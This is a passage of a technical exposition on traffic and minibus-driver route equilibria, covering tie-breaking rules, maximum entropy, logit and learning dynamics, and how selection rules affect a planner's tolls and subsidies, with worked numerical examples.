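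Even a well-founded ranking doesn't always describe how an individual driver could choose a route. *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational* (2023) describes Harsanyi's instability problem, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi. All used routes are equally good at equilibrium, so no traveller loses by choosing among them arbitrarily. But if all travellers do so, traffic can't stay at equilibrium. In the ten-unit example, if every driver chose A whenever the two roads were equally fast, all ten units would take A and have a travel time of 20, while a driver alone on B would have a travel time of 14.

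The case of the 80 drivers is different because their payoffs are flat. They could arrive one at a time, see how many others are working each route, and choose A as long as it pays no less than B. The first 60 would take A and the other 20 would take B, as the ranking requires. On congested roads, following the ranking "as far as equilibrium allows" requires drivers to stop switching at the right point, and the ranking doesn't specify how they would do that.

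### What counts as a separate route

The entropy rule favours no route, but its result depends on how the modeller divides the network into routes. Suppose the rickshaws on route A begin using two stands on the same street, each with room for 30 drivers and 120 waiting passengers, while fares, running costs and journey times stay the same. If the modeller treats the stands as two routes, there are now three routes that pay 100 each, and the rule puts 80/3, or about 27, drivers on each. The number of drivers on A rises from 40 to about 53, and the number of riders falls from 560 to 480, although nothing that matters to drivers or passengers has changed.

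With three stands of 20 places each, entropy puts 20 drivers at each stand and 20 on B. The forecast is then 440 riders, the same as if A ranked first. Dividing B into two equal routes instead would raise the forecast to 640. Splitting routes changes the forecast in the same way under the sum-of-squares rule. It doesn't change the forecast under a route ranking, provided the planner keeps the parts of A next to each other in the order. If A had two stands, one ranked above B and the other below it, 30 drivers would work on A and 50 on B, and they would serve 620 riders.

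The problem is much less serious when every equilibrium has the same link flows. Suppose a modeller recodes the north bridge of the river example as two parallel bridges that carry 250 trips each. However the two groups are split, the 500 northbound trips can be divided between the new bridges in the same number of ways. This multiplies every equilibrium's count by the same number, so the maximum-entropy equilibrium still has half of each group going north. In the rickshaw case, the number of drivers on A differs between equilibria, and dividing A multiplies the count by more when more drivers work there. The objection therefore applies to routes with flat payoffs or costs, and matters little for the common use of entropy, finding route flows on a congested road network.

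Defenders of entropy can reply that the modeller should count the routes that drivers regard as separate choices. If drivers first choose between A and B and then pick a stand, the modeller should count two routes. If they compare all three stands side by side, then about 53 drivers on A is the right forecast, because the second stand has changed how drivers choose. Other researchers have also compared proportionality with data on taxi trips, which can't be done for an arbitrary ranking because it isn't meant to describe behaviour.

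Another reply is to weight each route by its number of places before counting, so that a driver is twice as likely to try a route with twice as many places. Routes A and B have 60 places each, so the 80 drivers split evenly. After A is divided into two stands of 30 places each, the most likely split is 20 drivers at each stand and 40 on B, and the forecast is again 560 riders.

The weights then need their own justification. A modeller could instead weight routes by the number of waiting passengers, 240 on A and 600 on B, and dividing A wouldn't change these totals either. With these weights, about 23 drivers would work on A and 57 on B, and they would serve about 663 riders. In the learning process that Li and colleagues study, the weights correspond to how travellers choose among the routes before they have experienced the costs. A modeller could in principle learn this by asking drivers.

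## Equilibria reached through noise or learning

If no planner imposes a rule, the equilibrium depends on how drivers choose their routes. Drivers who misjudge costs slightly and drivers who learn from experience over many days can both reach the maximum-entropy equilibrium, but those who learn do so only from certain starting points.

### Choice with perception errors

In a stochastic user equilibrium, which Daganzo and Sheffi introduced in 1977, travellers take the route they believe is cheapest, and their beliefs contain random errors. If the errors are independent across routes and follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, the flow on route r of pair k is

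hᵣ = dₖ exp(−θcᵣ) / Σₛ exp(−θcₛ),

where the sum runs over all the pair's routes. This is the logit model. A larger θ means smaller errors. *Statistical inference of travelers' route choice preferences with system-level data* (2022) notes that researchers have interpreted θ as travellers' sensitivity to travel time, the accuracy of their perceptions, or the amount of information they have.

In the earlier ten-unit example, the user equilibrium puts seven units on road A. The logit equilibrium puts 5.7 units there when θ is 0.1, 6.7 when θ is 1, and 6.96 when θ is 10.

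Fisk showed in 1980 that a logit equilibrium minimises

B − E/θ,

where B is Beckmann's potential and E is the entropy of the route flows. When a little traffic switches routes at the minimum, the changes in B and in E/θ must cancel. With the earlier expressions for those changes, this means cₛ − cᵣ = (log hᵣ − log hₛ)/θ, which rearranges to the logit formula.

As θ grows, the entropy term matters less and the equilibrium approaches a user equilibrium. *Conditional Stochastic User Equilibrium as a Gibbs Distribution* (2026) shows that B exceeds its minimum by at most C/θ, where C is each pair's demand times the logarithm of its number of routes, summed over all pairs. In the ten-unit example, C is 10 log 2, or about 6.9.

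A short argument shows which user equilibrium the process approaches. Let g be the logit equilibrium for some θ and h any user equilibrium. Since g minimises Fisk's objective,

B(g) − E(g)/θ ≤ B(h) − E(h)/θ.

But h minimises B, so B(g) ≥ B(h), and the inequality can hold only if E(g) ≥ E(h). Every logit equilibrium therefore has at least as much entropy as every user equilibrium. The limit is a user equilibrium, so it must be the one with the most entropy. Li and colleagues credit this result to Larsson and colleagues (2001) and to Mamun, Xu and Yin (2011).

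The argument requires a convex potential but not strictly rising costs, so it applies to flat payoffs. In the 80-driver example, any split with 20 to 60 drivers on route A is an equilibrium, but the logit model puts 40 on each route for any θ.

Errors also make the forecast change more gradually near a tie. If A pays 100.4 and B pays 100, the user equilibrium has about 60 drivers on A. The logit equilibrium has 48 when θ is 1 per unit of pay and about 60 when θ is 10. To predict ridership near a tie, a planner therefore needs to know the size of the errors, which can't be learned from the limit of vanishing errors.

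### Why should the errors vanish?

Li and colleagues object that the limit assumes travellers always pick the best route, which many researchers reject. They add that nobody has explained whether, why or how perception errors would shrink to zero. Raising θ in a model doesn't explain why drivers would become more accurate.

*Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational* raises the further difficulty that, as the errors shrink, the cost difference between the used routes shrinks too, but travellers' preference for one over the other doesn't. In the ten-unit example with θ equal to 10, the two roads differ by 0.08 minutes, or about five seconds, yet 70% of travellers choose A. One would expect people to care less which road they take as the roads become more alike.

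The limit also depends on the kind of error. Suppose again that route A has two stands. If drivers misjudge each stand separately, the logit model puts about 53 drivers on A, as the entropy rule did. If they misjudge the whole street, making the same error about both stands, 40 choose A and 40 choose B. Neither result changes as the errors shrink. Daganzo and Sheffi preferred errors on individual links because routes that share links then share errors, but this makes the calculations much harder.

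### Averages and running totals

Learning models follow travellers from day to day. In the classic version, which Horowitz proposed in 1984, travellers estimate a route's cost as a weighted average of its past costs and then choose by the logit formula. *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026) uses a rule of this kind for commuters.

Averaging can't lead to the user equilibrium of seven units on A and three on B while θ is finite. If traffic stayed at that split, both averages would converge to 17, and travellers seeing equal averages would split evenly. The process can settle only at a logit equilibrium.

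*Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational* replaces the average with a running total. In this cumulative logit model, the value Vᵣ of each route changes every day by

Vᵣ(today) = Vᵣ(yesterday) + η cᵣ(yesterday),

and travellers choose by the logit formula with Vᵣ in place of cᵣ. The weight η measures how much attention they pay to the latest costs. A high total counts against a route.

In the ten-unit example, suppose θ is 0.04, η is 1 and travellers start with no preference. On the first day five units take each road, at a cost of 15 minutes on A and 19 on B. Those costs become the totals, and on the second day 5.4 units take A. On the eleventh day 6.75 units take it, and the number continues to rise towards seven. B's total levels off at about 21 minutes above A's because the daily costs of the two roads become equal, and that gap keeps 70% of the traffic on A. This explains why travellers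 would choose equally good routes in the proportions that equilibrium requires, which was Harsanyi's question.

Traffic on a slower road dwindles to zero. In an example with three units of traffic and three roads costing x, x + 1 and x + 2.25, where x is the traffic on each road, the first two settle at a cost of 2. The third would cost 2.25 even when empty, so the gap between its cumulative cost and theirs grows every day.

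The process converges to a user equilibrium from any starting point if η is constant and small enough, or if it shrinks to zero slowly enough. Weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink slowly enough, since their sum is infinite. If the weights shrink much faster, travellers stop learning before they reach equilibrium.

Large constant weights can prevent the process from settling. Computer scientists call the same rule multiplicative weights, and *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) gives a stability threshold for one unit of traffic on two identical roads, each with cost xᵖ at traffic x. The even split is locally stable if θη is below 2ᵖ⁺¹/p, which is 4 when cost is proportional to traffic. Above the threshold, travellers can crowd onto one road and then the other, and the total cost can be 2ᵖ times the minimum.

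Commuters seem unlikely to keep a total for years without forgetting any of it. Suppose travellers lose a share σ of each total every day. With η equal to 1, the totals settle at cᵣ/σ, so travellers behave as in a logit equilibrium with θ/σ in place of θ. If θ is 0.04 and σ is 1%, the effective value is 4, and 6.9 of the ten units take A. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) studies this kind of memory loss and finds that the resting point approaches the exact equilibrium as the loss shrinks to zero. Forgetting therefore offers one reason why errors might look small, because the errors stay the same size while the totals that travellers compare are large.

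### Where learning ends

On a network with many equilibria, Li and colleagues prove that the cumulative logit process ends at the one closest to its starting point. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(h, g) = Σₖ Σᵣ hᵣ log(hᵣ/gᵣ),

where g is the starting route flow and h is an equilibrium. D is zero when the two flows are identical and positive otherwise.

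The A–B–C network, with an upper and a lower link on each of two legs, shows why the start matters. The costs of upper-upper and lower-lower add up to the same amount as the costs of upper-lower and lower-upper, because each sum contains all four links once. Every day the two sums add equally to the totals, so by the logit formula the ratio

(upper-upper × lower-lower) / (upper-lower × lower-upper)

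never changes. A larger network has a ratio like this for every shift of traffic that leaves link flows alone. Li and colleagues show that these ratios single out the equilibrium with the smallest D.

Suppose the 60 travellers at first dislike changing levels, and 20 take upper-upper, 20 take lower-lower and 10 take each of the other routes. The ratio is 4. The equilibrium flows are then about 24 on upper-upper, 6 on upper-lower, 16 on lower-upper and 14 on lower-lower. The maximum-entropy flows are 20, 10, 20 and 10, with a ratio of 1. The initial dislike of changing levels persists although every route now costs the same.

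If the process converges, θ and η do not affect the endpoint. A small change in the starting point changes the endpoint only slightly, and any route used in at least one equilibrium stays in use if it carried traffic at the start.

Li and colleagues give two starting conditions that lead to maximum entropy. The first is that travellers know nothing and spread evenly over all their routes, which makes D equal to a constant minus the entropy. The second is that all travellers first value their routes by adding up the same link valuations. If a radio station tells all 60 travellers that the upper link of the second leg is quick, the upper-upper and lower-upper routes gain equally, and the ratio stays at 1.

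That second condition fails if groups receive different information. In the river example with two identical bridges, suppose three-quarters of the 500 trips from P to Q start on the north bridge because of a local rumour, while the 500 trips from R to S split evenly. The process ends with about 317 of the first group and 183 of the second on the north bridge. Maximum entropy would put 250 of each there.

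Li and colleagues also ran the process from 5,000 random starts on a network of the A–B–C shape with ten travellers. In equilibrium, one of the routes can carry anything from 0 to 30% of travellers, and the maximum-entropy equilibrium has 12% on it. When they drew starting flows uniformly, the endpoints covered the whole range. When they drew starting valuations from a bell curve centred on no preference, most endpoints fell near 12%. Both distributions peaked near 12%, which Li and colleagues take as confirmation that the maximum-entropy equilibrium is the most likely outcome however one starts. That conclusion is too strong, because both sampling methods treat the routes alike, and starts that favoured one route would move the peak.

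### Other ways of adjusting

Travellers might not keep totals. Li and colleagues compared the cumulative logit model with four other adjustment processes that also reach user equilibrium, using the small network and a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, which has 24 junctions, 76 links and 528 origin-destination pairs. On the Sioux Falls network, the maximum-entropy equilibrium uses 770 routes, and each process started with travellers spread evenly over them.

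| Process | How travellers adjust | Iterations on Sioux Falls | Routes still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative logit | choose by running totals | about 800 | 770 |
| Replicator | compare with a random fellow traveller and copy a better route, more often if the saving is larger | about 1,600 | 770 |
| Projection | shift flows against their costs, then take the nearest flow that meets demand | about 1,600 | just over 730 |
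| Smith | compare all routes and move to cheaper ones, more often if the saving is larger | more than projection, far fewer than best response | about 750 |
| Best response | a shrinking fraction moves to the cheapest route each day | about 30,000 | 770, though a few carry almost nobody |

The replicator process came very close to maximum entropy, and the other three fell clearly short of it. Li and colleagues explain the replicator's success by showing that, as the time between decisions shrinks to zero, it becomes identical to the cumulative logit process apart from speed. With larger steps, the two behave differently. On the small network, the replicator process needed more than 1,000 iterations to get close to the maximum-entropy equilibrium. With steps twenty times as large, it converged in 44 iterations but ended far from that equilibrium, which cumulative logit reached in 30.

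For every step size, the projection process ended at the equilibrium nearest to the start in straight-line distance. On the small network, the endpoints of the Smith and best-response processes changed with the step size. Even if a modeller knows that traffic is in equilibrium and where it started, they still need to know how travellers switch routes to identify which equilibrium it reached.

### Routes that nobody has tried

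In the cumulative logit model, travellers learn the cost of every route each day, including those they didn't take. On a large network, they wouldn't know all the routes exist. Li and colleagues therefore let travellers on the Sioux Falls network begin with one route per origin-destination pair and add the fastest route of each day. Traffic still reached a user equilibrium, but travellers never found a few of the routes used in the maximum-entropy equilibrium. Adding random noise to the link costs made them explore more and find all 770 of those routes, although convergence was slower.

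*Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) studies travellers who plan ahead and observe delays only on the roads they drive. In its example, road A causes a delay of 1 with a probability equal to the share of travellers who use it, and road B always has a delay of 1/2. Newcomers believe that the probability of a delay on A is 3/4 on average. Impatient travellers never try A, so it stays empty even though it would have no delay. Patient travellers risk a delay on A to learn about it, and as patience grows, the share on A approaches the equilibrium value of one half.

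Fudenberg and He prove that in general the flows of patient, long-lived travellers approach the set of user equilibria, but the proof doesn't determine which equilibrium they approach. Fudenberg and He note that in games more generally, this can depend on whether patience or lifespan grows faster.

### Flat payoffs and the 80 drivers

The theorem of Li and colleagues assumes strictly monotone link costs, which make link flows unique. It doesn't cover the 80 rickshaw drivers, because their equilibria differ in how many drivers work each route. Without this assumption, shared link valuations don't guarantee maximum entropy. Li and colleagues show this with three parallel roads that always cost 1, 1 and 2. If travellers start evenly spread, the process splits them equally between the first two roads, which is the maximum-entropy equilibrium. But if they share a prior belief that the first road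 is better, that belief never fades, because the two roads add the same amount to their totals each day.

Now suppose the 80 drivers switch routes gradually, and only to a route with a higher payoff. If 70 start on A, each driver there gets a payoff of about 86, so drivers move to B until 60 remain on A. If 10 start on A, B is the crowded route, and drivers move to A until it has 20. If they start at an equilibrium, no one moves.

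| Drivers on A at the start | Drivers on A at the end | Riders served |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 440 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 |
| 40 | 40 | 560 |
| 10 | 20 | 680 |

A temporary event can therefore have a lasting effect. If roadworks close B for a month and all 80 drivers work on A, the city ends up with 440 riders after B reopens. If the roadworks close A instead, the city ends up with 680 riders.

The equilibrium reached also depends on how strongly drivers respond to differences in pay. Suppose 70 drivers start on A. If each driver's daily chance of switching is 0.1 percentage points for every unit of extra pay, one driver leaves A on the first day and the number approaches 60 slowly. If the chance is 2 percentage points per unit, 20 drivers leave at once, and the other 50 stay on A because both routes now pay 100. The drivers who left have no reason to go back because the payoff is flat, whereas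 on a congested road the overshoot would change travel times and drivers would correct it.

The cumulative logit model has the same weakness here. If 70 drivers start on A, the equilibrium with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from that start has 60 on A. The weights satisfy the theorem's conditions on learning if θη starts at 0.1 and then falls to a half, a third and so on of that value. But with these weights, the first step takes the number on A to about 50, where it stays.

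Forgetting would gradually erase the effect of this history. Suppose 60 drivers are on A after the roadworks, their totals reflect that split, and they forget 1% of their totals each day. The routes have equal payoffs, so only the old difference in totals keeps more than 40 drivers on A, and that difference halves in 69 days. By then 51 drivers are on A, and in the long run 40 are, whichever route the roadworks closed. The city would need to know the drivers' recent history to forecast ridership in the following months, but not to forecast it several years later.

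## How the tie-breaking rule changes a planner's optimum

A city can move its drivers to a new equilibrium by charging a toll, paying a subsidy or changing fares. To compare prices, a planner has to forecast the equilibrium at each one, and that forecast depends on the tie-breaking rule where drivers are indifferent.

Let τ stand for the prices that the planner sets, Eq(τ) for the equilibrium set at those prices, and F(τ, h) for the planner's cost when the route flow is h. The planner's bilevel problem is to find the τ that gives the lowest F. If Eq(τ) holds several flows, F can take several values at the same prices, and the planner can proceed in one of three ways:

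- Optimistic selection assumes that drivers settle on the equilibrium with the lowest F. The planner solves min over τ of min over h in Eq(τ) of F(τ, h).
- Pessimistic selection assumes the equilibrium with the highest F. The planner solves min over τ of max over h in Eq(τ) of F(τ, h).
- A ranking, or any other fixed rule, names one equilibrium h(τ) for each τ. The planner minimises F(τ, h(τ)).

When the planner wants to minimise an objective, its value at any given prices is at least as high under a fixed tie-breaking rule as under optimistic selection, and at most as high as under pessimistic selection. If the planner wants to maximise something, such as ridership, these bounds reverse.

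Optimistic selection is the easiest to compute with, because the planner can treat the drivers' flows as extra decisions, subject to the equilibrium condition. Caselli, Iori and Ljubić (2026), in *Bilevel optimization with sustainability perspective*, survey applications in transport, farming, supply chains and other fields and find that modellers commonly assume an optimistic planner. Pessimistic versions appear mainly where caution matters more, such as in attacks on an opponent's supply network.

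Papadopoulos, Kordonis and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized Pareto-Improving Pricing-and-Routing Schemes for Near-Optimum Freight Routing*, use optimistic selection to define a baseline. They design payments that should leave every lorry driver at least as well off as today. Their model of today's traffic can have several non-equivalent equilibria, and they pick the one with the lowest weighted sum of total travel time and its monetary cost. This baseline is demanding because a scheme with a lower sum than the best equilibrium also has a lower sum than all the others. An individual driver may still do better in an equilibrium with a higher sum, as some of Milchtaich's travellers did.

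### When the choice is harmless

The tie-breaking rule makes no difference if F depends only on quantities that are the same in every equilibrium. Total travel time and toll revenue are the same in every equilibrium when each link's cost strictly rises with its own traffic, so a planner who cares only about those can ignore ties between routes. A planner who wants to limit cold-engine fumes can't ignore the ties, because the fumes depend on route flows, which can differ between equilibria.

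*Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (Kosay, Saltan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the tie-breaking rule does not change the planner's optimum. Computers at each intersection schedule vehicles individually, and the planner steers traffic by treating some requests to cross as if they had arrived earlier or later, which adds a fixed delay to each route or subtracts one. The paper first writes the planner's problem as choosing delays to minimize the highest total cost of any equilibrium. It then proves that, for any given delays, total cost is the same in every equilibrium, even if some link costs are flat, by the convexity argument that fixes each link's cost. The optimistic and pessimistic problems are therefore identical. On the Sioux Falls test network, delays of up to two minutes per intersection removed 71% of the gap between equilibrium travel time and the minimum.

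Their result depends on what the planner counts as a cost, because a toll transfers money, whereas an added delay wastes time. In the earlier example, the two roads always take 15 and 20 minutes, and the faster one has a toll worth five minutes. Every driver's cost including the toll is 20 in every equilibrium, but the total travel time for ten units of traffic is 150 if all of them take the faster road and 200 if none do. How the tie is broken therefore matters to a planner who counts only time, but not to one who also counts the toll as a cost to society.

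In the minibus model, the need for a selection rule also depends on the planner's objective. At any given fares, total driver profit is the same in every equilibrium, so a drivers' association that wants to maximise profit does not need a rule, but a transport department that wants to maximise ridership does.

### A subsidy for drivers on route B

In the 80-driver case, each driver earns 100 on either route if at most 60 drivers work there, and carries 4 riders on A or 10 on B. The equilibria serve between 440 and 680 riders. Suppose the city now pays each driver on B an amount s, where a negative s is a toll.

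If s is positive but no more than 25, B pays more than A until it is overfull. Drivers keep arriving until their share of B's 6,000, plus the subsidy, falls to 100, which happens at 6,000/(100 − s) drivers. B then serves all 600 of its riders, and each driver left on A carries 4, so total ridership is

R(s) = 600 + 4 [80 − 6,000/(100 − s)] = 920 − 24,000/(100 − s).

When B has a toll t of up to 25, A becomes the overfull route. A serves its 240 riders and each driver left on B carries 10, for a total of 1,040 − 60,000/(100 − t) riders.

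| Payment to each driver on B | Drivers on B | Riders served | Cost to the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 19.4 | 434 | −19 |
| −0.1 | 19.9 | 439 | −2 |
| 0 | 20 to 60 | 440 to 680 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 60.1 | 679.8 | 6 |
| 1 | 60.6 | 678 | 61 |
| 10 | 66.7 | 653 | 667 |
| 25 | 80 | 600 | 2,000 |

Ridership approaches 680 as a subsidy shrinks to zero, but 440 as a toll shrinks to zero. A tie-breaking rule can only set ridership when there is no toll or subsidy, so no rule makes the response continuous there. The logit model does give a continuous response, because it drops the assumption that every driver takes the best-paid route. With θ equal to 1 per unit of pay, it forecasts 449 riders with a toll of 1, 560 with no toll or subsidy, and 671 with a subsidy of 1.

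An optimistic planner would set the subsidy s to zero and expect 680 riders. A pessimistic planner expects 440 riders at zero and just under 680 with any tiny subsidy. Halving the subsidy brings the forecast a little closer to 680, but removing it drops the forecast to 440, so the pessimistic problem has no best subsidy. In practice the planner would choose a small one. A subsidy of 0.1 secures 679.8 riders for 6 units of money, so here the pessimistic planner loses almost nothing.

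An optimistic planner, who assumes the best equilibrium at a tie, always has an optimum when choosing from a closed and bounded range of prices, but a pessimistic planner, who assumes the worst, may not. Because payoffs are continuous, the limit of a sequence of equilibria is an equilibrium at the limiting prices. The best equilibrium at a tie is therefore at least as good as any limit of equilibria at nearby prices, and the worst is at least as bad.

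Suppose the city could instead sign a contract with a bus company that would certainly carry 600 people. Leaving the rickshaws alone looks better if the planner ranks B first, which gives a forecast of 680 riders, or weights routes by their waiting passengers, which gives 663. The contract looks better if the planner ranks A first (440 riders) or maximises entropy (560). A subsidy of 0.1 beats the contract under every rule, because the equilibrium is then unique.

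The tie-breaking rule also changes the apparent benefit of a subsidy. Compared with doing nothing, a subsidy of 1 adds 238 riders if the planner ranks A first, adds 118 under the entropy rule, and loses 2 if the planner ranks B first. These figures differ only because the rules give different forecasts for ridership without the subsidy.

Real drivers may ignore small differences in pay. If nobody switches for a gain of 1 or less, a subsidy of 1 may have no effect, because a driver on A who sees 101 on B stays on A. A subsidy of 2 would still work, and ridership would be between 673 and 678. The subsidy has to exceed the largest gain that drivers ignore, which a planner would have to learn from the drivers.

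### The ambiguity premium

Yu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems*, proposes reporting each candidate policy's value in the best equilibrium and the gap between its values in the worst and best equilibria, which Yu calls the ambiguity premium. Yu's contribution is to use this gap, an old idea, to screen policies.

Yu's main example has one unit of traffic and two parallel links that cost 1.0 and 1.2 however many people use them. The planner sets tolls x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 2. If y₁ and y₂ are the shares of traffic on the links, the planner's cost is

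F = 1.5y₁² + y₂² − 0.3(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) + 0.05(x₁² + x₂²).

The squared shares represent congestion, the subtracted term is toll revenue, and the last term discourages extreme tolls. When 1.0 + x₁ = 1.2 + x₂, users are indifferent and any split is an equilibrium.

The optimistic optimum lies on that line, at tolls of 1.6 and 1.4. If 41% of users take the first link, the planner's cost is 0.382. But everyone taking the first link is also an equilibrium, with a cost of 1.246. The ambiguity premium, which is the difference between these two costs, is 0.864, more than twice the optimistic cost.

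Unlike in the rickshaw case, a small change in price doesn't secure this optimum. Raising the first toll to 1.61 sends everyone to the second link, at a cost of 0.81, and lowering it to 1.59 sends everyone to the first link, at a cost of 1.25. No tolls near 1.6 and 1.4 guarantee the 41–59 split the planner wants. Optimistic selection is a reasonable shortcut when some nearby price would make the planner's preferred equilibrium, or something very close to it, the only one, but it is misleading when the planner prefers a split that drivers have no reason to maintain.

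The example's problem arguably arises because the planner counts congestion that users don't feel. If the squared terms are delays, users should feel them too, through an extra cost of 1.5y on the first link and y on the second, where y is the link's share of traffic. The equilibrium is then unique, and tolls of 1.57 and 1.40 produce the 41–59 split, at which the planner's cost is about 0.38. Yu's version fits better if the squared terms represent harm to other people, such as noise for residents.

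Yu also allows for approximately rational users by admitting any split whose average cost is within ε of the lowest possible. The figures below use ε = 0.10, and the worst case in each row is the sum of the first two numbers.

| Tolls | Best case | Ambiguity premium | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 0.382 | 0.864 | 1.246 |
| 1.6 and 1.2 | 0.391 | 0.449 | 0.840 |
| 1.6 and 1.0 | 0.489 | 0.389 | 0.878 |
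| 1.6 and 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.228 | 0.990 |
| 2.0 and 0.0 | 1.063 | 0.137 | 1.200 |
| no tolls | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.500 |

Lowering the second toll from 1.4 to 1.2 barely changes the best case and nearly halves the premium. However, the best-case cost of 0.391 requires 42% of users to pay 0.2 more than they need to. The second link is now 0.2 cheaper, so strictly rational users would all take it, and the planner's cost would be 0.840.

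Tolls of 2.0 and 0.0 have the lowest premium in the table, but their worst case is much worse than that of 1.6 and 1.2, because nearly all the outcomes they allow are poor. Among all tolls, a pair near 1.66 and 1.34 has the lowest worst case, about 0.826. A best pessimistic policy exists here because the worst case doesn't drop suddenly at a tie. Yu proves that it changes continuously with the prices when the tolerance is positive and user costs are convex.

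The premium is at most the width of the set of acceptable responses times the fastest rate at which the planner's cost changes across that set. Yu shows that the premium shrinks at least as fast as √ε if the users' objective grows at least quadratically away from a single optimum. The ten-unit example, with costs 10 + x and 14 + x, meets this condition if the objective is Beckmann's potential, which equals 141 + (x − 7)², where x is the flow on road A. Flows that bring the potential within 0.25 of its minimum therefore lie between 6.5 and 7.5. On roads with flat costs, the set of acceptable flows stays wide even when ε is zero.

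### Planning for the worst equilibrium

Ban and co-authors applied the pessimistic approach to second-best tolls, which a planner can charge on only some of the roads. They describe the usual optimistic method as risk-prone and their own as risk-averse. For each set of tolls, the risk-averse planner finds the equilibrium with the highest total cost, then chooses the tolls for which that cost is lowest.

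In Milchtaich's network of cars, vans and taxis, the tie-breaking rule determines whether a planner sees a reason to set a toll. Each class can take a bypass or a route through town, and when the cars' fixed cost on one town link is exactly 6, every traveller's equilibrium cost can be anything from 18 to 24. An optimistic planner forecasts 18 and sees no reason for a toll. A risk-averse planner forecasts 24 and has reason to charge cars a toll of 0.1 on that link, because this would leave only the equilibrium at 18. Nobody would pay the toll, since the cars take the bypass in that equilibrium.

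How hard the worst case is to find depends on the equilibrium set and the planner's objective. If the equilibria form a polytope and the objective is linear in the route flows, like the number of lorries passing a school, finding the worst case for given tolls is a linear programme, which standard software solves easily. If the planner's cost is strictly convex in the flows, as in Yu's example, the worst case is always at a corner of the polytope, and a city network has too many corners to check one by one. Yu searches from several starting points and warns that the result may not be the true worst case.

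A planner who prepares for the worst equilibrium can also end up preparing for one that drivers would rarely reach. If each of the 80 drivers chose a route by tossing a coin, the equilibrium with 440 riders would be extremely unlikely, yet it determines the pessimist's forecast. Ban and co-authors later proposed a risk-neutral version that averages over the equilibrium set. For the 80 drivers, an even average gives 560 riders at s = 0, the same as the entropy rule. But averaging requires a probability for each equilibrium, and a recent closure of route B would make the one with 440 riders the most likely.

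### How ties affect sensitivity analysis

Many methods for setting tolls improve an initial guess in small steps, which requires calculating how the equilibrium responds to a small price change. This calculation is called sensitivity analysis. In the ten-unit example with a toll τ on road A, the flow on A is 7 − τ/2, so each unit of toll removes half a unit of traffic. At τ = 14, road A is empty but costs exactly as much as B. Further increases don't change the flow, so the slope of the response switches from −1/2 to 0 at that toll.

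Masiha, Elahi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* that such kinks appear wherever the set of used routes changes, even when link flows are unique. The number of kinks can grow in proportion to the number of routes. Gradient methods rely on a derivative that doesn't exist at these points.

Kinks are much milder than jumps. Masiha and colleagues prove that the equilibrium link flow can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in prices, provided the potential grows at least quadratically around its minimum. The multiple is inversely proportional to the rate of growth. To see the effect, let the two roads cost 10 + ax and 14 + ax. The flow on A is then

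x_A = 5 + (4 − τ)/(2a),

as long as this is between 0 and 10. With a = 1, a unit of toll moves half a unit of traffic. With a = 0.01, it would move 50 units, so all ten switch roads as the toll rises from 3.9 to 4.1. With a = 0 they all switch at exactly 4, and there is no limit on how sharply flow responds to price.

Ridership has a jump of this kind where the rickshaw subsidy is zero, so a computer that estimated the slope there by comparing nearby subsidies would get a meaningless answer. Comparing a subsidy of 1 with a toll of 1 gives an estimated rise in ridership of about 122 per unit of subsidy. Comparing a subsidy of 0.1 with a toll of 0.1 gives about 1,200, and smaller steps give still larger numbers.

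Masiha and colleagues' method adjusts the prices without derivatives. It moves them slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, computes the equilibrium both times, and uses the difference in the planner's cost to choose the next step. An earlier approach runs an equilibrium solver for a fixed number of steps and differentiates through the computation, which gives the slope of an approximation that may differ from the slope of the true response. The convergence proof for the newer method assumes that the planner's cost never changes faster than some fixed rate, so it covers kinks in that cost but not jumps.

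If the planner's cost depends on route flows, the slope itself depends on the tie-breaking rule. In the A–B–C network, 30 of 60 travellers use the upper link on the first leg and 40 use the upper link on the second. If a toll moves one more traveller to the upper link of the second leg, the tie-breaking rule determines how many more take the route that uses both upper links.

- If the modeller fills this route first, it carries the smaller of the two upper flows, which is 30. It stays at 30, so the answer is none.
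- Under maximum entropy it carries 30 × 40/60 = 20, and the extra traveller adds half a traveller.
- If the modeller instead empties the lowest-ranked route, the one that uses both lower links, the upper-upper route carries 30 + 40 − 60 = 10, and the extra traveller adds one.

The entropy formula is smooth as long as every route carries some travellers. Filling from the top creates another kink where the two upper flows are equal, even though the link flows have no kink there.

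### Prices that leave no tie

A planner can avoid the need for a tie-breaking rule by setting prices at which the desired allocation is the only equilibrium, which economists call unique implementation. Jalota and Tsao show two ways to do this for minibus drivers.

One is a cross-subsidy, in which the city charges drivers on lucrative routes and pays the money to drivers on the others. Let xᵢ be the number of drivers that the planner wants on route i, πᵢ the payoff each would earn there without any transfer, and π̄ the average of these payoffs over all drivers. The city gives each driver on route i

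τᵢ = π̄ − πᵢ,

which is a toll if it is negative. Every driver then earns π̄ at the target, so nobody gains by switching and the target is an equilibrium. The payments add up to zero, because the amounts above the average cancel those below it.

In the earlier example of 100 drivers, all of them take the lucrative route when there are no tolls or subsidies, and each earns 100. If only the 10 drivers needed on that route stayed there, they would earn 1,000 each and the 90 on the ordinary route would earn 99 each, an average of 189.1. A toll of 810.9 on the lucrative route and a subsidy of 90.1 on the ordinary one make this allocation an equilibrium in which every driver earns 189.1. It is the only equilibrium, since both routes are exactly full and an extra driver on either would lower the pay there.

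The target is the only equilibrium if each route has a positive margin and riders who are willing to queue, because Jalota and Tsao's uniqueness proof for such routes still holds when the city adds a fixed transfer to each payoff. If riders won't queue, the formula can fail to remove a tie. For the 80 drivers, the planner's target is 20 on A and 60 on B, where both routes pay 100. The formula therefore gives no transfers, and the city can end up with anywhere from 440 to 680 riders.

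For such cases Jalota and Tsao prove that the planner can come as close as it likes to the highest ridership, or the highest total profit, with a unique equilibrium and a balanced budget. They assume only that margins are positive. The proof has four steps:

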